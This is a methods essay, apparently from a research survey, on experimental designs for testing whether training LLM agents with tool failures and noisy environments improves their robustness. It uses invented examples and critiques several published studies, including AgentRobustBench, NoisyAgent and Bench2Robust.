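Wu and colleagues' TravelPlanner experiment tested agents only with working tools, so it does not show how agents trained with or without faults perform when tools fail. Other teams compare a fault-trained agent with the same model before any reinforcement learning, which does not separate the effect of the faults from the effect of the rest of the training.

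Subtracting one gap from the other removes any influence that adds the same number of points to both tests. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) uses this calculation to compare how much two kinds of language model lose when their training switches from text alone to text with images. The switch also changed the text itself, and the effect of that change cancels only if it is the same size in both kinds of model. Unequal effects remain. For instance, longer training can widen an agent's gap while its retention stays the same, so retention is worth checking too. In Sakib's experiment, retention rose from 0.63 to 0.71, so training with faults does better on both measures.

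### Separating an outage from an extension

The grid gives a clear result only if faults are the only difference in training. In the search agent example, the team also extended the run after the outage. A factorial experiment separates the two effects by training agents with both the outage and the extension, with each alone, and with neither. The figures in this invented example are success rates under faults.

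| | Planned length | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| No outage | 52% | 60% |
| Outage | 53% | 62% |

A team that has only the extended outage run and an ordinary run would compare 62% with 52% and see a ten-point benefit. The other two combinations show where it came from:

effect of length = [(60 − 52) + (62 − 53)] / 2 = 8.5 points

effect of the outage = [(53 − 52) + (62 − 60)] / 2 = 1.5 points

interaction = (62 − 60) − (53 − 52) = 1 point

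The interaction is the outage's effect with the extension minus its effect without it. This interaction is small, so the averages describe both rows and columns well. If the outage instead had no effect at the planned length and added eight points in the extended run, its average effect of four points would describe neither case.

All four agents also need a test without faults, to show whether the extension narrowed the gap or only made the agent more capable.

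The number of training runs needed depends on the standard deviation σ between runs of the same recipe. With *s* runs of each combination, the standard error is σ/√*s* for the effect of length or of the outage, and 2σ/√*s* for the interaction. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ at the 5% level, the experiment needs about (2.8σ/Δ)² runs per combination, or (5.6σ/Δ)² for the interaction.

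| Effect in the invented example | Runs per combination if σ is 2 points | Runs per combination if σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Length, 8.5 points | 1 | 3 |
| Outage, 1.5 points | 14 | 88 |
| Interaction, 1 point | 126 | 784 |

(A real experiment needs at least two runs per combination, since a single run gives no estimate of σ.)

Detecting the outage's effect would take 56 runs in all with the smaller σ and 352 with the larger. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports about 64 GPU-hours for one run of an eight-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks. At that rate, the two experiments would take about 3,600 and 22,500 GPU-hours. Refuting the ten-point claim would take much less compute. With three runs per combination and a σ of 5 points, the 95% interval for the outage's effect would be roughly −5 to 8 points, which excludes 10.

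Reinforcement learning researchers have had advice on such calculations since at least the tutorial *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018). It is easy to use the wrong σ in them. *What Broke & Why* warns against substituting variation between checkpoints of one run, or between samples of test questions, for variation between independent runs. Changing only the seed can also miss much of the variation. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained agents on three separately collected datasets, with eight seeds for each. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in scores. Most of the rest was due to the choice of dataset or was explained by neither factor.

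Saved checkpoints can reduce the training needed for the factorial experiment. Suppose the planned length is 200 steps and the extended run stops at 231. The outage run provides both entries in its row of the table, at steps 200 and 231. Continuing the undisturbed run for 31 more steps provides the missing entry in the other row. This works only if the learning rate does not depend on the planned length, since a run whose learning rate has fallen almost to zero by step 200 cannot simply continue. Using checkpoints also makes the estimate of the length effect more precise, because both scores in a row come from the same run. The estimate of the outage's effect still compares different runs.

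A team may suspect more than two events, for instance because it also changed a memory limit. Adding or removing them one at a time does not reveal interactions. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out that if two components help only in combination, testing either one alone will not show it. That study tested four components of a coding agent in eight of the sixteen possible combinations, chosen so that interactions between two components could not distort the estimated effect of any single component.

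*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) applied the same idea to five changes in how language models are built and trained, using 16 of the 32 possible combinations with two seeds each. The largest gains mostly added up, and some smaller interactions appeared with both seeds. Running only some of the combinations causes aliasing, which means that certain effects cannot be separated. With three suspected causes and only four combinations, for example, the effect of the memory limit can be indistinguishable from the interaction between the outage and the extension.

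### Replaying an incident

After a real outage, a team can train two branches from the last checkpoint before it. One branch replays the outage from the log of failed calls, and the other has working tools. Both start with the same optimiser state and task queue, follow the same rule for lost episodes, and stop at the same step. The team then tests each branch with and without faults.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe this method for language model pretraining. To test whether models learn facts from documents that mention two names together, they alter such documents in one stretch of the training data, retrain from the checkpoint just before it, and compare the result with the original model. The rest of the pretraining data stays the same in both branches. An agent in reinforcement learning produces its own training episodes, so once the branches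 differ, their later data differ too. These differences are part of the outage's effect, but they also make the result noisier.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) shows how strictly a small experiment can control that noise. Truong trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97 and disturbed the training by changing one setting for 200 steps. Each checkpoint was continued in three pairs of branches, and the disturbed and undisturbed branch in each pair used the same seed and batches. As a check, Truong also ran undisturbed branches twice and required the two copies to match bit for bit, because two models that have drifted apart can still have the same rounded accuracy.

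After 500 steps, the effect of the disturbance was highly reproducible compared with the differences between checkpoints. It became less reproducible over longer periods, as random variation accumulated. A team replaying an outage should therefore test its branches soon after the outage as well as at the end of training.

Large agent runs can rarely match bit for bit, and even tiny differences can matter. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small perturbations early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, although this sensitivity fell rapidly as training went on. A single pair of branches may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the outage. Running the undisturbed branch twice gives a first idea of how large such differences are.

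Replaying training without a suspected cause can help rule it out. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes sudden jumps in a language model's training loss that coincided with particular batches of data. The researchers went back to an earlier optimiser state and skipped those batches, but the jumps returned later. They attributed the jumps to an underlying instability of the model and optimiser rather than to individual batches. Similarly, if an agent becomes equally robust when its replay leaves out the outage, the outage was probably not the cause.

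All branches from one checkpoint share the same training history, so repeating them shows only how the outage affected this agent at this point in training. Another run might have responded differently. A general claim about outages therefore needs branches from several independent runs.

If retraining is too expensive, the saved checkpoints of two existing runs can still give a rough estimate of an outage's effect. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) estimates how training on a text changes a model's performance on it by subtracting the change on texts that the model did not train on. Suppose an agent's success rate under faults rises from 44% to 52% across an outage, and an undisturbed run's rises from 45% to 51% over the same steps. The estimated effect is 8 − 6 = 2 percentage points. This assumes that both runs would have improved equally without the outage. The assumption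 is more plausible if their success rates rose in parallel at earlier checkpoints, but that cannot rule out the effect of another change at the same time as the outage.

### Losing the same number of episodes at random

An outage exposes the agent to failing tools and also spoils episodes. A matched-loss arm reproduces only the loss of episodes. If the outage spoiled 900 episodes between steps 121 and 125, the software removes 900 randomly chosen episodes from the same steps of a branch with working tools. If the original run scored its spoiled episodes as zero, the software scores the randomly chosen episodes as zero instead of removing them. If this branch becomes as robust as the one with the outage, the agent did not need to see failing tools to become robust.

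Psychologists use a similar arrangement called a yoked control. In a classic experiment, one dog could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while a second dog received the same shocks but its panel did nothing. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) adapts this design to two copies of a language model. Both copies train on the same answers and receive the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depend on what it answered.

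The study also included copies of the model that received no rewards in this phase. They later learned a new task about as fast as the yoked copies, so rewards unrelated to a model's answers did little harm to its later learning. Without these copies, a difference between the two main arms could have meant either that having control over rewards helped or that lacking it hurt. A branch with no outage and no lost episodes serves the same purpose in an outage experiment.

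When an experiment removes training data, the loss of data alone can account for a large part of the effect. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), researchers trained a model on another agent's work in a computer terminal. Leaving out half of the turns in which the agent gathered evidence relevant to the task lowered the new model's score from 20.6% to 17.6%. Leaving out the same number of observation turns at random lowered it to 19.1%. About half of the three-point drop therefore came from training on fewer observation turns, though differences this small need repeated runs to confirm.

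Removing episodes at random can match the number lost to an outage, but not the kinds of episodes lost. An outage mostly spoils long episodes and those that rely on the broken tool. The software can choose control episodes with similar length and tool use, but it cannot match them on features that nobody recorded.

In Sakib's experiment, one group of agents trained with working tools and random false failures, which provides a partial control of this kind. When tested with tool faults, these agents completed 56.6% of their tasks, compared with 56.4% for agents trained without any faults, so false failures alone did not make the agents robust. This evidence is weaker than a matched-loss arm would give because the number of false failures did not match the number of failures caused by tool faults.

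### Varying the dose

If an outage makes an agent more robust, outages of different lengths should have different effects. A dose series tests this by training branches from one checkpoint with outages of, for example, 0, 5, 10 and 20 steps, and stopping them all at the same step. Because every branch trains for the same total number of steps, extra training cannot explain a steady rise in robustness with outage length. Robustness could also rise and then fall, since a long outage can teach the agent to avoid the tool. With only two doses, this pattern could look like no effect.

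Plesner and colleagues tested how grading errors during training affect a model. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs and, with a fixed probability, inverted all the test results in a group of episodes. They used three to six seeds per setting and always evaluated the trained model with correct grades. When trained without errors, the model scored 89.0% on average. Its score stayed within one percentage point of that at error rates up to 20%, was 2.0 points lower at 30%, and was substantially lower at error rates of 40% and above.

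Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, which helps to explain the pattern. At an error rate of *p*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the correct one, so the learning signal keeps 60% of its strength at an error rate of 20%, 40% at 30%, and none at 50%. A series that follows a prediction like this is more convincing than a single comparison. However, the 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from −2.9 to +1.8 points, and it covers only variation between seeds on the same 90 problems.

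The pattern of errors seems to matter as well as their rate. At a 10% error rate, the model's best score averaged 89.1% when errors hit whole groups (every episode of a prompt) and 86.4% when they hit individual episodes, though the second figure comes from only two runs.

Dose and training length can also be hard to separate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model training with a faulty grader using

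J = share of correct answers rewarded − share of wrong answers rewarded

In their model, errors slow learning but do not change the final result, as long as J is above zero. If J is below zero, the model being trained gets steadily worse. Their experiments on programming tasks showed the predicted reversal.

An outage that falsely fails 20% of correct episodes and never rewards wrong ones gives J = 0.8. At step 200, the affected agent may therefore look like one with less training, and the difference may disappear later. Comparing the two arms at several steps would show whether it does. The model assumes that errors affect all correct behaviour equally, so it does not cover an outage that penalises only calls to one tool.

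### Unfamiliar faults and changes in behaviour

An agent trained on faults may learn to handle only those faults. Sakib kept two kinds of fault out of training. In one, a change goes through but the tool reports a timeout, and in the other, a record comes back with a field missing. On these faults, agents trained without faults completed 77.0% of tasks and agents trained with other faults completed 77.2%, so the 5.4-point gain on familiar faults did not carry over. Part of the reason may be that the unfamiliar faults did less damage, which left less room for improvement.

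In another test, which made the first attempt at every change fail and let later attempts through, training with faults raised success from 56.8% to 68.7%. Together these results suggest that the agents had learned to retry failed changes more than to deal with faults in general. Training with faults showed no benefit when 10% of eligible calls went wrong instead of 25%. At that lower rate, agents trained with faults scored 79.5% and agents trained without them scored 80.3%.

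Counting what agents do after a fault tests a proposed explanation more directly. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) compares an agent trained in an undisturbed environment with one trained under randomly varied disturbances. On tests with temporary errors, the first agent failed 808 times and the second failed 702 times. The second agent gave up without making another call in about 240 of its failures, compared with 380 for the first, but made a wrong call in about 462, compared with 428. Training with disturbances made the agent more persistent after an error, but these counts do not show that it became better at choosing the right call.

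Testing the same checkpoint with and without its tool can also correct a plausible explanation of why training helped. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that can zoom in on parts of an image. Training mostly reduced errors that the tool had caused on problems the model could already solve, and did much less to help the model solve new problems with the tool. The trained model failed 370 hard cases both with and without access to the tool, and in 271 of them it never called the tool when it had access.

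Longer training can also make an agent more persistent, so a change in behaviour does not identify its cause. The counts have to come from experimental arms trained for the same length.

### What sharing fault schedules achieved

Sakib mainly studied how to distribute faults among training episodes. If each of the eight attempts in a group has its own faults, one may earn a higher reward only because its tools happened to work. Sakib therefore compared separate fault schedules with one schedule shared by all eight attempts. Each new group received a new schedule, and the average fault rate was the same in both designs.

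Attempts at the same task can involve different calls in a different order, so the software needs a way to match calls across attempts. Sakib's schedules identify each event by the tool, the record it concerns and the number of times the agent has made that request. If the first refund on a certain order fails in one attempt, it also fails in the others, even if one agent looked up the customer first. An earlier version identified events by counting calls, so one extra lookup would have shifted every later fault. The final tests used the same method to give all agents the same schedules.

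The variance of the reward R for a task has two parts:

Var(R) = σ²(environment) + σ²(policy)

The environment part is the variation in average reward between fault schedules. The policy part is the variation between attempts under the same schedule, including differences in how well the agent handles the same fault. Sakib estimated both by running eight attempts under each of eight schedules for 16 tasks. The difference between two rewards in a group has a variance of 2[σ²(environment) + σ²(policy)] with separate schedules and 2σ²(policy) with a shared one. Since the environment accounted for about 35% of the variance at the start of training, sharing a schedule reduced the variance of these differences by about 35%.

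Shared schedules make comparisons fairer but do not guarantee better updates. If a harsh schedule makes all eight attempts fail, the agent learns nothing from that group. Rewards were identical in 52% to 54% of groups with shared schedules, compared with about 13% of groups with separate ones.

Sharing the grader's errors across a group can even make the updates noisier. Sakib gives a simple case where a model chooses between two actions with equal probability, only one action is correct, and the grader wrongly fails 10% of correct choices. In groups of eight, sharing the errors lowers the variance of reward differences from 0.495 to 0.450 but raises the variance of the update from 0.0026 to 0.0058. All the correct choices push the model in the same direction, and a shared error cancels the whole update, while separate errors remove only a few of these pushes at a time.

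For the actual agents, by contrast, sharing lowered the variance of the basic update at all eight checkpoints that Sakib examined. The reduction was 40% to 63% for tool faults and 21% to 30% for grading errors.

Sakib registered the hypotheses and decision rules before 13 of the 14 training runs and disclosed that the other run was a pilot that had already been completed. The main measure was success under faults on validation tasks, averaged over the course of training. Sharing had to raise this measure by at least 3 points on average and improve it with each of the three seeds.

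| Seed | Lead of sharing over the course of training | Final success, shared | Final success, separate | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.4 points | 65.4% | 61.4% | +4.0 points |
| 1 | −0.2 points | 64.1% | 63.1% | +1.0 point |
| 2 | +5.9 points | 71.0% | 60.8% | +10.2 points |
| Mean | +3.7 points | 66.8% | 61.8% | +5.1 points |

The average was large enough, but the second seed's result was slightly negative, so the study missed its main criterion. The final lead is also uncertain, with a t-interval over the three seeds of about −7 to 17 points.

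The evidence that training with faults helped at all is firmer. In the test with faults, all six runs trained with faults, shared or separate, finished between 60.8% and 71.0%, while the two runs trained without them finished at 54.6% and 58.2%. However, this comparison was only a reference, not one of the registered hypotheses.

The secondary results were mixed. In the test where every first attempt at a change failed, agents trained with shared schedules led those trained with separate ones by an average of 5.4 points across three checkpoints. That met the registered rule, but the 95% interval runs from −1.0 to 12.2 points. On unfamiliar faults, the scores were 79.5% with shared schedules and 77.2% with separate ones, which met the criterion that sharing be no more than 3 points worse. With grading errors in place of tool faults, sharing led by only 0.3 points over the course of training,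 which did not meet the criterion for that test.

Sakib trained both arms of each pair on the same type of accelerator. Mixing types could have distorted the comparison. When Sakib trained one of the agents with shared grading errors on two types, with the same seed, data and schedules, its average validation score was 0.902 on one and 0.852 on the other. If the higher score had replaced the lower one in its pair, the average lead of the agents with shared errors would have risen from 0.3 to 1.9 points. A single repeat cannot show whether the accelerator, its software or ordinary variation between runs caused the difference.

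### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, measures and decision rules before the results exist, so that readers can see if the measure changes later. Without the registered criterion, Sakib could have reported the five-point final lead as the main result, and readers would not have known that the original plan used a different measure.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because researchers can try many versions and report the one that worked. Some researchers argue instead that it is pointless when an experiment with an AI agent costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. The paper recommends disclosing how many prompts and models were tried beforehand. Training runs cost far more, but once an agent exists, a team can cheaply try different fault rates, checkpoints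 and scoring rules until one shows a benefit.

A team can preregister the replay of an unplanned outage. Before starting, it can fix the fault schedule, the checkpoint to test, the treatment of lost episodes, the number of seeds or a rule for increasing it, and the result that would count against the outage as the explanation. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that its main result was first read at three seeds and that the number was then raised to eight under a registered rule. An apparent anomaly in that study turned out to be noise from using only two seeds.

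*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists each registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. The researchers also trained models with three more seeds and left them unexamined for a later replication.

Registering a study does not fix a weak design. Sakib disclosed having already seen results on the test tasks during the pilot, and having changed the simulator after an early version in which faults explained very little of the variance in reward. The results therefore apply to an environment built so that luck would matter.

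### Choosing when training runs are scarce

These designs differ widely in cost, and none of them rules out every alternative.

| Design | Extra training | What it separates | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | all missing combinations, with repeats | outage, length and their interaction | other changes that came with the outage |
| Replay from a checkpoint | two branches per repeat | the outage from everything before it | that another run would respond differently |
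| Matched loss | one more branch per repeat | failing tools from lost episodes | differences in the kind of episode lost |
| Dose series | one branch per dose and repeat | a graded effect from a coincidence | a different pattern beyond the tested doses |
| Unfamiliar faults | none | a general skill from a learned response | that something else in training produced the skill |
| Counts of behaviour | none | one explanation of a gain from another | that longer training changed the behaviour |

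Before running any new training, a team should test the checkpoints it already has, with and without faults, using the same fault schedule for all of them. In the invented example, the outage run scored 53% at its planned end and 62% after the extension. These two scores alone suggest that most of the gain came during the extra steps.

If the team can then afford one more run, it should be as long as the extended run but without the outage. The cheapest way is to continue the existing undisturbed run. If its last checkpoint no longer exists, the team can branch from the outage run just before the outage. In the example, the agent trained longer without the outage scores 60%, so the extension alone is enough to produce most of the ten-point gain. Repeating the extended outage run would be a worse use of the money because it would have the same confound.

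One such run is not enough to tell whether the outage contributed the remaining two points. With a σ of 5 points between seeds, two single runs have to differ by about 14 points before the difference can be distinguished from seed variation. If a team already has an undisturbed run of equal length and still sees a difference that large, it would learn more from a matched-loss branch, because lost episodes are then the main alternative explanation.

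## Published claims that training on faults makes agents robust

Four papers from 2026 report that agents cope better with faults after training on altered tasks or unreliable tools. Unlike Sakib, none of them compares repeated training runs with and without faults, but their published results can still rule out some explanations.

### Errors that a model never met in training

In *AgentRobustBench*, researchers took 199 single-turn tasks from five older tool-use benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, which form four groups.

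| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 4 | typing errors in the request |
| Tool list | 6 | a second tool with the same name |
| Tool labels | 6 | a wrong tool whose name suggests that it is cheap |
| Runtime errors | 6 | a timeout instead of a reply |

The harness creates a runtime error by returning a fixed error message in response to the model's first tool call. The scorer then grades only the model's next turn and gives full credit for a correct call, even if the message reports invalid credentials. A model that sensibly tells the user about the login problem therefore fails.

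The researchers trained the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with an existing GRPO recipe called ToolRL, but replaced the recipe's 4,000 ordinary examples with altered ones from every group except runtime errors. They call the method ToolRL-DR. DR stands for domain randomization, a robotics technique that varies training conditions widely so that fewer real conditions are unfamiliar. They compared the resulting model with the public ToolRL checkpoint, which another team had trained from the same starting model on ordinary examples.

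On runtime errors, the robustness gap was 31.5 points for the public checkpoint and 23.1 points for the new model, a reduction of 8.4 points, or 27%. The new model's training included no runtime errors.

This claim has good support. The new model cannot have memorised responses to the error messages, and it beat the public checkpoint on all six kinds of runtime error. The two models scored about the same without faults (64.3% and 63.8%), so greater general skill does not explain the difference. By the counts described earlier, the new model also gave up less often after an error. Another model, trained on an even mixture of ordinary and altered examples, improved by a similar amount.

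### Persistence lost in ordinary training

The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as it was before either team trained it. Those results change what the 27% means.

| Model | Success without faults | Success under runtime errors | Robustness gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points | 0.61 |
| Trained on ordinary examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points | 0.51 |
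| Trained on half ordinary, half altered examples | 65.8% | 42.6% | 23.2 points | 0.65 |
| Trained on altered examples only | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points | 0.64 |

Ordinary training widened the gap by 7.8 points, while training on altered examples left it almost unchanged. Most of the 27% therefore reflects the new method avoiding the harm done by ordinary training. The method looks somewhat better when measured by success under runtime errors. The model trained only on altered examples leads the public checkpoint by 8.9 points, but 4.8 of those points only make up for what ordinary training lost. The other 4.1 points are a gain over the starting model, equal to 49 more successes in 1,194 trials, and the researchers report no significance test for that gain.

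ToolRL training on ordinary examples had a similar effect on the other two starting models in the benchmark, making them better at the tasks when the tools worked and slightly worse when the tools failed.

| Starting model | Without faults, before and after | Under runtime errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.3% and 70.4% | 36.8% and 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8% and 63.8% | 37.1% and 32.3% |
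| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% and 62.8% | 34.3% and 33.2% |

A supervised version of ToolRL, which trains the model to imitate ordinary examples, did far more damage. That model completed 59.8% of tasks when there were no faults and about 2% under runtime errors. This is likely because ordinary examples contain no failed calls, so training does nothing to maintain the model's habit of retrying. However, two other training recipes raised success under runtime errors in four of five comparisons with larger Qwen3 models.

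One explanation for the ToolRL-DR result is therefore that training on altered examples preserved persistence that ordinary training removed. The results for individual errors only partly fit this explanation.

| Runtime error | Before this training | Ordinary examples | Altered examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | 19.1% | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Timeout | 54.3% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Refused login | 19.6% | 10.6% | 21.6% |
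| Malformed reply | 54.3% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
| Server error | 39.7% | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| Unexpected format | 35.7% | 38.2% | 45.2% |

The new model only matches the starting model on rate limits and timeouts. It is 7.5 points better on server errors and 9.5 points better on unexpected formats, so it may have learned something new there, although each figure comes from only 199 tasks.

A direct test of this explanation would be to count how often the starting model gives up after an error, but the researchers published such counts only for the public checkpoint and the model trained on altered examples. In another test, they let the timeout recur on up to three calls, and the public checkpoint's recovery rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They did not run this test on the new model, so it is unclear whether it would retry more than once.

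### A dose response in one group of four

The researchers also report a dose response, meaning that more altered examples in training led to smaller gaps. They base this on the wording and tool-label groups, where they say the half-altered model falls between the other two. Their main results support this only for tool labels.

| Robustness gap | No altered examples | Half altered | All altered |
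|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 2.0 points | 4.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Tool list | 14.3 points | 15.2 points | 14.7 points |
| Tool labels | 45.0 points | 36.4 points | 33.1 points |
| Runtime errors | 31.5 points | 23.2 points | 23.1 points |

On wording, the half-altered model has the largest gap of the three, though the differences are well within the margin of error. On runtime errors, training on half as many altered examples had the same effect as training on the full number. A modest number of altered examples may be enough, but the same pattern would appear if both new models differed from the public checkpoint in some way other than the altered examples.

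Differences in training may confound the comparison. The researchers trained both new models themselves but used another team's public checkpoint for comparison without retraining it. They followed the public code and settings, which limits the possible differences, but they chose their own checkpoints using 79 altered validation tasks that did not exist when the other team released its model. The new models trained for 153 and 156 steps, and the paper does not report the number of steps for the public checkpoint.

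Each arm also has only one training run, and the reported intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. They are too narrow even for that. The interval of ±1.6 points for success on altered tasks is about what 3,522 independent tasks would give, but the altered tasks are variants of the same 199 tasks.

The missing control would take little compute. Each of the new runs took just over nine hours on two workstation GPUs, and a full test of one model takes about five minutes on a faster GPU. Three more runs, on ordinary examples, would show how much the public checkpoint differs from a matched one and how much such runs vary.

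An appendix does contain one well-matched comparison. The researchers trained two models on the same number of altered examples for the same number of steps, but only one model's examples included altered tool labels. That model scored 30.3% on the tool-label test, and the other scored 23.0%. This is good evidence that training on altered labels helps with labels altered in the same way, although there is again only one run per model.

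Part of that gain may come from learning the benchmark's conventions. In one test, the user asks for the capital of Brazil. The altered list adds a tool called "cou_info.cap" next to the original "country_info.capital", and the scorer accepts only the new one. A model trained on such lists can learn which tool the scorer accepts. The researchers do not report how these two matched models handled runtime errors, which would have shown whether altered labels also contribute to persistence.

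### NoisyAgent and the gain without noise

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained their own comparison models. Their method, NoisyAgent, exposes an agent to tools that return errors, incomplete results, misleading values or needless detail, and to simulated users who are vague, change their minds or add irrelevant information.

Training starts without noise. The software later adds noise to some of the episodes for each task. Whenever the success rate in noisy episodes comes within five points of the rate in clean ones, the software makes the noise harder and adds it to more episodes, up to half of them.

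The software computes advantages separately for clean and noisy episodes. Suppose all four clean episodes of a task succeed and two of the four noisy ones do. If the software compared all eight together, every success would get an advantage of +0.54 and every failure −1.62, so the clean episodes would get credit partly because their task was easier. With separate groups, the clean episodes get zero, the noisy successes +0.87 and the noisy failures −0.87. *Bench2Robust* also uses half clean and half faulty episodes, but compares all sixteen attempts at a task together.

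Chen, Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with NoisyAgent, and trained comparison models with the same underlying algorithm, a relative of GRPO called GSPO, in clean environments. On retail tasks with noise, the smaller NoisyAgent model scored 36.40% and its clean-trained counterpart 31.80%. NoisyAgent also led when there was no noise, by 47.59% to 46.49%. The part of its lead that is specific to noise is therefore

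(36.40 − 31.80) − (47.59 − 46.49) = 4.60 − 1.10 = 3.50 points

The same calculation is possible for all six sets of tasks. The table gives NoisyAgent's lead over clean training in points.

| Tasks | 8B, with noise | 8B, without noise | 32B, with noise | 32B, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 4.6 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Airline | 5.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Telecoms | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
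| Food delivery | 5.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| In-store services | 1.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Travel | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 3.8 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 1.8 |

On average, 2.5 points of the smaller model's lead and 2.9 points of the larger model's are specific to noise. That is roughly two thirds of the benefit, and the rest is a general improvement. Any one of these differences could be due to chance. On the retail tasks, for example, the standard error of the 3.50-point difference would be nearly 4 points if task difficulty were evenly spread. But the lead is larger with noise in all twelve comparisons, which would be very unlikely if the differences came only from chance in the test episodes.

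On retail tasks, Qwen3-8B had a gap of 11.2 points before training, 14.7 after clean training and 11.2 after NoisyAgent. Unlike in ToolRL, clean training raised success under noise, from 24.1% to 31.8%. Retention stayed at 0.68 after clean training but rose to 0.76 with NoisyAgent, so NoisyAgent did more than preserve what the starting model could do.

All the methods trained for 100 steps with the same batch settings, so they were better matched than those in *AgentRobustBench*. Compute probably still differed, because noise makes episodes longer. In retail tests, the smaller NoisyAgent model made 6.7 tool calls per episode without noise and 11.4 with it, while the clean-trained model made 7.4 without noise. If half of NoisyAgent's training episodes were noisy, it would average about 9 calls, roughly a fifth more than the clean-trained model. The training budget is also uncertain, because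 the main text implies 2,048 episodes per step and the appendix implies 512.

In tests without noise, the smaller NoisyAgent model also wrote about 24% more text, including its reasoning, than its clean-trained counterpart. Some of its general gain could come from writing more.

The method depends on mixing clean and noisy episodes. On food-delivery tasks, a model trained with noise in every episode scored 13.25% when tested with noise and 14.75% without. The model trained without noise did better on both tests, scoring 16.00% and 21.25%. The gap between the two scores was smaller for the model trained with noise (1.5 points against 5.25) because it did poorly on both tests. The training schedule uses clean episodes to measure progress, so removing them probably disrupted the schedule as well.

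NoisyAgent's scores combine user noise with tool noise, so they do not show how much better the agents cope with tool faults alone. The test uses much the same kinds of noise as the training. Chen, Cai and colleagues report four test runs per model but no repeated training runs. Their main text describes synthetic training tasks, but an appendix lists tasks from the two test benchmarks. If the models did train on test tasks, both arms would benefit, but the results would be weaker evidence of performance on new tasks.

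Chen, Cai and colleagues also looked at 23 retail tasks that NoisyAgent completed under noise and the starting model did not. In 78% of them, the starting model had collected the necessary information but never took the final action, such as processing a return. Because this compares a trained model with an untrained one, it does not show that training with noise taught the agent to finish these tasks. The clean-trained model might have completed many of them too.

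### Faults, hints and rewards in Bench2Robust

Almost all of Qwen3-4B's six-point gain in *Bench2Robust*, described in the first section, is specific to faults. The model gained a similar 6.9 points in a version of the test that added alternative tools. Qwen3-8B gained about four points in the original test but 2.8 in that version, and it lost 1.5 points without faults.

The cause is less clear, because Chen, Nguyen and colleagues changed several things at once. During training, the prompt contained hints about how often episodes had recovered from each error, which tools could replace each other, and when to retry or stop. A five-stage curriculum moved from brief faults to blocked tools and then to impossible tasks. The reward gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, favoured shorter episodes and fell to zero if the agent repeated the same call four times. They mainly compare the trained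 model with the same model before this training. A run with the same tasks, hints and reward but no faults would show what the faults contributed.

In another comparison under faults, a model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 23.0%, the untrained model 23.2% and the full method 45.9%. But the full method had hints in its prompt during the test, and those hints alone raised the untrained model's score to 41.6%. Training therefore accounts for only about 4 of the nearly 23 points between the full method and ordinary GRPO. The test also included the 937 tasks used for training.

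The ordinary GRPO run is a weak control. Success without faults went from 65.3% to 64.9%, so the run seems to have taught the model very little, and the paper does not make clear whether it included faults. The software also updates the hints after each test episode using the benchmark's grade, so an agent with hints gets feedback that the others lack. With the hints frozen, the untrained model scored 37.8%.

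The gains on other kinds of task were small. Without hints, the retail-trained model scored 2.7 points higher than the untrained one on 584 airline tasks and 1.5 points higher on 200 function-calling tasks. Each comparison used a single test run, so either difference could be due to chance.

### Synthetic environments with known answers

In *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) started with simple synthetic tasks whose correct tool call they knew. They then made the tasks harder by adding irrelevant tools, rewording requests, or burying tool replies in long logs. They call these environments oracle-preserving because the correct call, or oracle, stays the same, so software can still check the agent's answer.

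In some tasks the tool returns an error or wrong content. A language model then judges the response and rewards the agent for recognising the problem, for example by reporting a connection error to the user. *AgentRobustBench* would count the same response to a timeout as a failure, because the agent makes no second call. Training that improves an agent's handling of faults by one of these standards could therefore lower its score on the other.

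The method improved tool use on two general benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B rose from 56.5% to 59.9% on BFCL and from 53.0% to 59.3% on ACEBench. The 7B version rose from 54.1% to 57.2% on BFCL and from 42.6% to 51.2% on ACEBench. The synthetic tools did not overlap with those in the benchmarks, and scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge barely changed. The method also raised both scores when Xu and colleagues applied it to models already given supervised training on tool use.

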